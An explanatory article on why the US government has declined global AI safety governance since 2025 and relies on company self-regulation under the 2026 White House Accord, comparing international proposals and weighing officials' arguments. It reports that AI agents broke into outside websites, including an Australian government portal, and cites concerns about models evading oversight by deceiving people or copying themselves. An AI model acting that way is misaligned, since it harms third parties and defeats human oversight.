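# The US rejection of global AI safety governance and its reliance on company self-regulation

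## How the United States came to decline a global framework

Since 2025 the US federal government has refused to join any international arrangement that would set or supervise safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has left most of the work of making these systems safe to the companies that build them. The policy's main document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, rather than the usual technical sense of a system far more capable than any human.

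The policy reversed that of 2023 and 2024, when the United States signed the declarations of the first two international summits on AI safety and the White House spoke of building an international framework with its allies. The reversal has limits, since the Trump administration signed an international declaration on AI in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Few companies can build one, and most of those are American. Nolan (2026) wrote in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A framework without the United States would therefore miss much of what it was meant to cover.

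An agreement is *multilateral* when many states make it, usually through a standing body or a conference, and *bilateral* when two states do. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is multilateral because 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it. In autumn 2025, the United States and China made a bilateral deal to partly roll back their trade and technology controls for one year (Dawn, *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*).

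A *binding* agreement creates legal duties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a member state that keeps a stock of nerve gas violates international law. A *non-binding* agreement records what the signatories intend, and a state that later ignores it breaks no law. The New Delhi declaration and all the other summit declarations in this history are non-binding.

*Self-regulation* means that companies, alone or as an industry, set the rules for their own conduct and check their own compliance. For example, a firm might write its own test for when a model is too dangerous to release, then judge the results itself. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company makes without taking on a new legal duty to keep it, such as the promise several firms made in 2023 to develop watermarks for AI-generated content.

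*Global governance of AI* usually means any rules, standards or oversight that states agree on through bodies open to all or most of them. US officials use the phrase more narrowly, to mean central control by such bodies, and they reject it in that sense.

### Taking part, 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden's administration also began with company promises. On 21 July 2023, seven firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect their unreleased model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September.

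The White House presented these promises as a first step. In its July fact sheet, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it announced an executive order and an attempt to pass bipartisan legislation. It also said it would work with allies on "a strong international framework to govern the development and use of AI" and had already consulted twenty governments about the commitments. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action".

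The first AI Safety Summit followed on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government (2023) called the result a world-first agreement. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and said that many of these risks were international by nature and best addressed through cooperation. They agreed only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop safety policies country by country while accepting that national approaches might differ, and meet again in 2024. They created no regulator and no common rules, so even at its most cooperative the United States had not accepted a global authority over AI.

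The Seoul summit of May 2024 went into more detail. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the summit's three texts, all of which the United States joined. Ministers said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Leaders also agreed to link their national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and study their risks. According to the UK government, the network would include the US institute, share information about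 models and monitor safety incidents.

Sixteen companies also made promises at Seoul. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu among them. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; also in AGORA), the companies agreed to manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open with outsiders about how they did it.

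### The turn of January and February 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Three days later he signed an order instructing agencies to find and undo measures taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. These were domestic decisions, but they removed the programme that the Biden administration had been offering other countries as the American part of a common approach.

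The United States broke with other countries at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, where it did not sign a non-binding statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About sixty countries signed, including China and India. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Axios, *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*), and warned that excessive regulation, particularly in Europe, could kill a young industry. The United Kingdom, which had hosted the earlier summit at Bletchley, also did not sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government thought the statement was too vague on global governance and said too little about national security.

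The United States was not alone in declining or in losing interest in safety as the theme of these meetings. Some policymakers whom Nolan cited a year later saw Paris as the point where the summit series turned from governance to commerce. The American refusal still stands out because the United States had helped write the agenda due for delivery in Paris.

### The United Nations and New Delhi

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in which every member state can speak. During the Assembly's high-level week in September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios noted that no US official spoke at AI Safety Connect, a side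 event on international "red lines" for AI whose panellists included people from the safety institutes of Canada, China and Singapore.

China, by contrast, supported a global framework. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in South Korea that autumn, after Trump had flown home, President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules.

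The next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, has caused some confusion about what the United States did there. Kratsios told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back AI adoption. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive US news site, reported the speech before the organisers released the final declaration and concluded that the United States would apparently not endorse it.

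The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which came out late on Saturday 21 February. Nolan reported that both the United States and China had signed, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed the United States among the signatories, alongside the European Union, the United Kingdom, Iran and Russia. The best evidence is the copy that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which lists the USA as endorser number 86. Accounts give different totals only because states kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later.

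| Summit text | Date | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
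| New Delhi declaration | 21 February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes |

The United States had refused to sign in Paris, but it could sign the New Delhi declaration without giving anything up, which makes its signature easier to reconcile with Kratsios's speech. The declaration creates no body with authority over anyone. It labels nearly every platform and set of principles in it "voluntary" and stresses respect for national sovereignty. Its passage on security endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to the administration's own policy. It never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", which appear throughout the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

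The company promises made in New Delhi had moved in the same direction. Firms agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

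### September to December 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal. Other laboratories had followed with similar reports, and several leaders of the American AI industry had called for a coordinated slowdown.

In September 2026, the G20 group of large economies, chaired that year by the United States, held a technology meeting before the UN General Assembly. On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and for the leading countries to share information about emerging dangers. Later that day, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he added that the United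 States would watch the technology closely through its Department of Justice. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. Gold's opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) called the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without ground rules from governments.

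A week after the UN speech, Trump met the industry's leaders in Washington and announced the Accord, under which the companies would submit to internal and external reviews. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said, as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Five of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had made similar commitments to the Biden White House in 2023; the sixth was Elon Musk's SpaceX. Biden's officials had described company promises as a bridge to legislation and an international framework, whereas Trump told reporters that there was wide agreement on "self-regulation" and that the Department of Justice and the FBI already supplied the regulation. On 4 October he announced a federal task force, the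 Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy and follow up the Accord.

At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump restated the international position in its broadest form, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The position had not changed since Kratsios spoke at the UN fourteen months earlier, but the reasons officials stressed had. In Paris, Vance treated the preoccupation with safety as the obstacle. At the UN in 2025 and in New Delhi, officials complained about centralised control and bureaucracy. By the autumn of 2026, they mostly argued that global rules would stifle growth and make the country lose its lead.

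Trump had also become more cautious about AI, after earlier dismissals of such concern as "hand-wringing". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements, and that "we have to be very careful in managing those". His new caution followed the incidents and the executives' appeals, which suggests that events at home drove it, although no official has said so. It did not bring him closer to Xi, who called at the same meeting for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

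On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies to settle how the companies would carry out the Accord. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

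## What the international proposals would have done

US officials have rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" as though the two were the same thing. The proposals from other governments, UN officials and campaigners range in power from a panel of scientists whose yearly report any government may ignore to an international authority that could send inspectors into an American data centre. Whether "centralized control" is a fair description depends on the proposal.

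### A scale of powers

International bodies in other fields hold six kinds of power, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. Scientific assessment: experts summarise the evidence for every government, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming.
2. Discussion: governments meet regularly, compare policies and publish a summary.
3. Common standards: governments agree on shared technical rules. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, gives the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that replaced a patchwork of national aviation rules with one framework. A government that departs from an ICAO standard must notify the organisation, but ICAO cannot fine it.
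4. Incident notification: governments must warn each other of accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 they agreed a convention under which a state must report a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders.
5. Inspection: outside officials check on site that a state is keeping its promises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material.
6. Binding limits with penalties: a treaty forbids certain conduct, and states that break it face sanctions or lose trade.

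Nearly all of these powers apply to national governments. A treaty binds a government, which then passes laws that bind its companies. An international official could fine OpenAI or Google in the United States only if American law first gave that official the power.

### The UN Scientific Panel

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, proposed a scientific panel and a recurring dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. UN members committed to both in the Global Digital Compact the same month, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details.

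The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, set up a 40-member Panel to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it sees a need. The resolution limits the Panel to non-military AI and gives it no right to obtain companies' records or test their models.

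Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two of the same nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose any interests that could affect their independence. The UN Secretariat supports the Panel "within existing resources", so any extra money has to come from voluntary contributions, which donors must make publicly. The Assembly invited governments and the private sector to contribute, so an AI developer could help fund the body that assesses its products.

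A resolution of this kind binds the UN's own staff and budget. It does not require any member state to act on the Panel's findings, and it places no duty on companies.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the Panel without a vote, according to its entry for the resolution, so the United States did not vote against it. American diplomats did demand a vote at the same meeting and cast the only vote against, but on a different text, about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

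The recorded vote on the Panel came in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports. Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The European Union welcomed the appointments in a statement joined by Canada, Israel and South Korea, which put the United States at odds with its closest allies.

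The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, published its first report on 1 July 2026. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel's members also said that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

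According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the Panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. It also reported that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The Panel counted more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines worldwide and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

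The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work. But findings can be hard to distinguish from recommendations. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quotes the Panel as finding that AI needs "stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards". Although this is only advice, an American official who expects the Panel to build a case for regulation can cite it.

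### The UN Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year where all UN members, companies, researchers and campaign groups can discuss AI. Its subjects under the August 2025 resolution include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models, help for poorer countries and the compatibility of national rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary but do not make decisions for the participants. The resolution does not provide for treaty negotiations.

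The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states were invited, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. Tanner and colleagues overstate the attendance when they write that all 193 states sat at the same table. The United States took part despite having voted against the appointment of the Panel's members. Katie Strickland, an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

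The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four points of "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if its risks are also weighed; gaps in computing power and skills decide which countries benefit; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points commits a government to any action.

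The preparations also showed that the meeting focused little on the dangers of frontier models. In consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Most of the governments that the United States accused of wanting to control its technology were mainly concerned with getting access to it.

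### What Guterres asked for in September 2026

In the speech Xinhua reported, Guterres urged shared safety information and a multilateral risk management framework. These two steps went further than either body.

Sharing information on new risks is a form of incident notification. It could be a duty to report within a set time, as in the 1986 nuclear convention, or an informal exchange between government laboratories. A risk management framework is a form of common standard. The best-known American example, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, gives companies a voluntary method for identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. A UN version could also be voluntary, or it could become the basis of a treaty with reporting duties. Governments have not written the terms that would decide this.

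Guterres could not have imposed either proposal, because a Secretary-General can propose and persuade, but member states make the agreements. His term also ends on 31 December 2026.

### The Council of Europe convention

One of the instruments is already a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe can join, as the preamble anticipates by referring to "other signatories" and other states with the same values (Council of Europe, 2024). The Biden administration signed the convention the day it opened, but its duties bind a state only after ratification.

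A state that ratifies the convention must have laws or other measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These duties apply in full to public authorities. For private companies, each state may apply the convention's rules or address the risks by other appropriate means. States may also exempt national security activities entirely.

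The convention therefore binds states, but only weakly. Its members report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them, so a majority cannot impose new duties on a member that objects. The convention also covers a different subject from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, since it sets no capability thresholds for frontier models and does not require anyone to stop training one.

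### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed this organisation, known as WAICO, in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create it a year later. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July.

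*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider cooperation and better access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's aims. Neither aim requires WAICO to have power over its members. Participants in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with The Straits Times' count of ten African founders.

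For now, WAICO is a forum for discussion and technical help. It is more durable than the Dialogue because it will have a permanent headquarters, planned for Shanghai, and its members could later use it to write common standards. The United States has not joined, so WAICO has no authority over it. Any standards it set could still affect American companies if member countries required products sold there to meet them.

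### Red lines and inspectors

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is one of two further proposals that would give an international arrangement real force. More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed it in September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. Their examples included giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human permission. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had made red lines one of his four priorities at the Geneva Dialogue, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

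Leaders of OpenAI, an American company, helped to popularise the idea of an international inspectorate. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits of them, check their compliance with safety standards and restrict their deployment. The following month Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create one.

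A government that accepts full IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then visit, compare the records with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect any removal between visits. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency has no power to punish, and the United States, as a permanent member of the Council, can veto any sanctions.

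An AI inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards would place its heaviest burden on the United States, which bears only a light one under the nuclear system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, and the United States voluntarily opens some of its civilian sites to inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to monitor the places where companies train frontier models. If the Panel's figures on supercomputers are a fair guide, about three quarters of the computing power it would monitor is American.

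### How well "centralized control" fits

| Proposal | Main power | Could it compel a state? | Could it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Scientific assessment | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | No | No |
| Guterres's September 2026 proposals | Incident notification and common standards | Only if states put them in a treaty | Only through national law |
| Council of Europe convention | Common standards, in a binding treaty | Yes, after it ratifies | Only through national law |
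| WAICO | Discussion and technical help | Not on its published aims | No |
| Red lines agreement | Binding limits with penalties | Yes, after it joins | Only through national law |
| IAEA-style inspectorate | Inspection | Yes, after it joins | Through national law, with inspectors on its premises |

The phrase fits the inspectorate and the red lines agreement reasonably well, but governments have created neither. It does not fit the two UN bodies that Washington has most often attacked. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios, speaking in New Delhi, complained of the Dialogue's "general atmosphere of fear", but that is not a complaint about control. The phrase partly fits the convention, which creates legal duties but leaves each government to decide how to meet them.

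### Could weak bodies become strong ones?

The American objection makes more sense as a prediction about what the panel would become. On this view, a harmless panel would grow into something larger, so the US should object before it has staff, established ways of working and supporters.

There is good evidence that supporters of the Panel and the Dialogue hope the two will grow. The advisory body that proposed them did not recommend an international AI agency, but it wrote in the same report that one with powers of verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres called for "shared rules" and said the Dialogue would begin to "turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026). Ressa announced the red lines call at the General Assembly in 2025, and Bengio signed it.

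Under the August 2025 resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where members may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

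The ozone treaties show how quickly a research agreement can lead to binding limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research, monitoring and the exchange of information. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, and by 1992 they had agreed to phase out the main ones in rich countries by 1996. If members of the Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can use a two-thirds vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits also bind those who voted against them. The Protocol restricts trade in these chemicals with states that stay out, so governments that had accepted the research treaty in 1985 soon had to choose between binding limits and a loss of trade.

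The usual reply is that a state can refuse each later step. The ozone case partly supports this, because joining the Vienna Convention did not oblige a state to join the Montreal Protocol. The United States chose to join the Protocol in 1988, under President Ronald Reagan, and accepted its voting rule when it ratified.

Climate policy is a closer comparison, because the UN wants the Panel to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, agreed a framework convention in 1992, and added binding emission cuts for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States took part in the IPCC and ratified the convention, but it never ratified Kyoto, so the cuts never bound it. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up a stronger inspection agreement with wider access to sites, but it too applies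 only to states that accept it, and Brazil, for one, has not.

A state can lose its power to refuse new international duties if it joins a treaty that lets a majority add them, as the Montreal Protocol does, or if staying out of a treaty would mean losing too much trade. Neither risk arises from the Panel or the Dialogue for the United States. A government worried that its obligations would gradually grow could take part in both and save its objection for the first draft treaty that includes majority voting or trade penalties.

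These bodies may well lose influence instead of growing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that scientific panels can prompt collective action when they balance credibility with political support, and "lose authority and wither" when they do not. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. CSIS judged in 2025 that American rejection had already made it much less relevant in the near term, since governance means little without the country that leads in the technology.

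The trade risk remains even if the United States stays out of the talks, because if other countries agree on common standards, American companies will have to meet them to sell there. The American vote of February 2026 did not stop the Assembly from appointing the Panel's members, and boycotting later talks would give the United States less influence over those standards.

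## The US government's argument and its critics

American officials have explained their rejection of global AI governance mainly in five speeches. Michael Kratsios spoke at the UN Security Council in September 2025, at the New Delhi summit, and at the Security Council again on 23 September 2026. Trump raised the subject at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 and at APEC in Shenzhen two months later. Neither man set out the whole argument in a single speech. Kratsios stated most of the principles, while Trump talked mainly about beating China.

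Put together, their reasons come to six premises:

1. International bodies would bring AI under bureaucratic, centralised control, which would slow its adoption.
2. Each people's own representatives should make the rules for that people.
3. A focus on speculative risks protects large companies from competitors, shuts out poorer countries and can serve tyrannical control.
4. The United States leads in AI, and restraint would hand the lead to China.
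5. Domestic measures already keep development safe.
6. Many international efforts are only symbolic.

They conclude from these premises that the United States should stay out of any global governance of AI but remain free to talk to other governments and sell to them. Premise 2 is a claim about who has the right to govern. The other premises are factual claims, so evidence can support or weaken them.

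### Control and symbolism

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, used nuclear power as his example of the harm done by excessive caution, saying that it promised abundance but the world left it "unrealized" for decades. The example applies better to national regulation than to international bodies. Reactor building in the United States slowed because of rising costs, domestic licensing and the public reaction to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The IAEA cannot license or forbid a civilian reactor, and it must promote nuclear energy under its statute.

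UN officials deny that they are seeking control. Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for technology, called the charge "a misrepresentation" in an NBC News report, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He said regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions". That is accurate for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can give orders to a state or a company.

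The administration has better evidence in the European Union, an international body whose AI Act binds 27 countries. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that American officials contrasted their lighter approach with Europe's at the G20 technology meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. But the EU can pass such laws only because its members gave it lawmaking powers by treaty, and the UN has no comparable powers.

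The administration also worries about who would write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by CSIS, it complained that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. This objection is more specific than the one about bureaucracy, and harder to dismiss. China has invested heavily in international standards bodies, though CSIS describes the results as mixed.

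Some of the hostility has little to do with AI. In his September 2026 UN speech, Trump also promised to oppose global taxes and rejected global government, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). An official with those views will distrust a UN body on AI whatever its mandate.

The day before that speech, however, a group of governments had proposed something closer to what the US government fears. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, called for international controls on frontier models, including mandatory, independent safety tests before deployment and international reporting of incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification"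 and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Irish Times remarked that this sounded something like the "globalist scheme of control" that Trump had attacked. An institution with powers of verification would sit near the top of the scale of powers described above, although the signatories asked states only to explore the idea.

Kratsios made the complaint about symbolism in his New Delhi speech, telling delegates that serving their own people did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He did not say which efforts he put in which group, but one candidate for the first is the Global Dialogue, which CSIS judged to matter less for its immediate regulatory effect than as a symbolic signal of political will.

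The Dialogue's symbolic nature does not by itself explain the US absence, though. The day after Kratsios spoke, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is almost entirely voluntary. CSIS noted that Washington could have treated the Dialogue the same way, as an easy diplomatic gesture. The administration would probably answer that joining the Dialogue lends authority to a process it expects to grow, whereas signing a single text does not.

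The same body cannot be both symbolic and controlling at the same time, since a body without powers cannot centralise anything. Kratsios avoided this contradiction in New Delhi by using "either" and "or", which lets him apply the two complaints to different bodies. In September 2026 he connected the complaints by telling the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This argument is coherent, but it depends on the prediction that weak bodies will grow strong over time, which the record of ozone and climate diplomacy only partly supports.

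The choice Kratsios offered, between a gesture and a surrender of sovereignty, also leaves out most useful international cooperation, which lies somewhere between the two. An agreement to warn other states of serious AI accidents would have practical effects, and a government that joined it would give up little except secrecy about its own accidents. The common standards that ICAO writes for aviation also have practical effects and require states to give up little. Even if both extremes are bad, that does not justify the United States in refusing all cooperation.

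### Rules made by each people's own representatives

Kratsios told delegates in New Delhi that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He was blunter at the Security Council seven months later. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said Americans' own elected representatives would make the rules for Americans, and added, "You should do the same for your people."

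The most attractive part of the argument is that voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad law but not an international official. Countries also want different things from AI, so a single global rule on speech or privacy would offend some of them.

The difficulty is that AI can harm people who have no vote where the developer is based. After OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, Australia's parliament could regulate what OpenAI sold in Australia, but it had no say over how the American company trained and tested its agents. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* made a similar objection to Kratsios's first Security Council speech, using the larger examples of a pandemic caused by a weapon that someone abroad had designed with AI's help and a self-replicating cyberthreat. Neither American voters nor American law would have any power over the people responsible.

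The best reply is that sovereign states can cooperate without a global authority. Kratsios spoke in 2025 of the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen". That year the United States told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive" but that it stood "ready to engage with countries". Governments already cooperate this way to pursue criminals across borders, through extradition and shared evidence. Such cooperation works best after a crime with a known culprit and less well for prevention, because a state that wants to stop an accident abroad needs some prior agreement about how foreign developers behave.

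Even read strictly, the principle permits treaties. Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so if the United States joined a treaty on AI, Americans' elected representatives would have made the rule. The principle rules out obligations that others impose on the United States without its consent, but these are rare in international law. The first Trump administration saw no conflict between the principle and international cooperation on AI. According to CSIS, it endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

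The administration has also applied its principle unevenly. Before the G20 meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press member countries not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to Curi. But a foreign parliament that creates an AI regulator is doing what Kratsios told other governments to do. At home, Republican lawmakers tried in 2025 to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it, and Common Dreams reported that a Republican congressman later introduced a bill for a temporary ban. Such bans would restrict state legislators, who are also elected representatives. Supporters can answer that Congress has the constitutional power to set one national rule for commerce between states, and that fifty sets of rules would burden companies. Advocates of international rules make a similar argument about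 countries, saying that problems that cross borders should be handled at a higher level.

Axios (2025) pointed out that if the United States stays outside global AI governance, it may have no part in the agreements other countries make for dealing with a disaster caused by AI.

### Speculative risk, incumbents and tyranny

In September 2025 Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In New Delhi he said that such a focus "entrenches incumbents", isolates developing countries and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyrannical control" in the name of safety.

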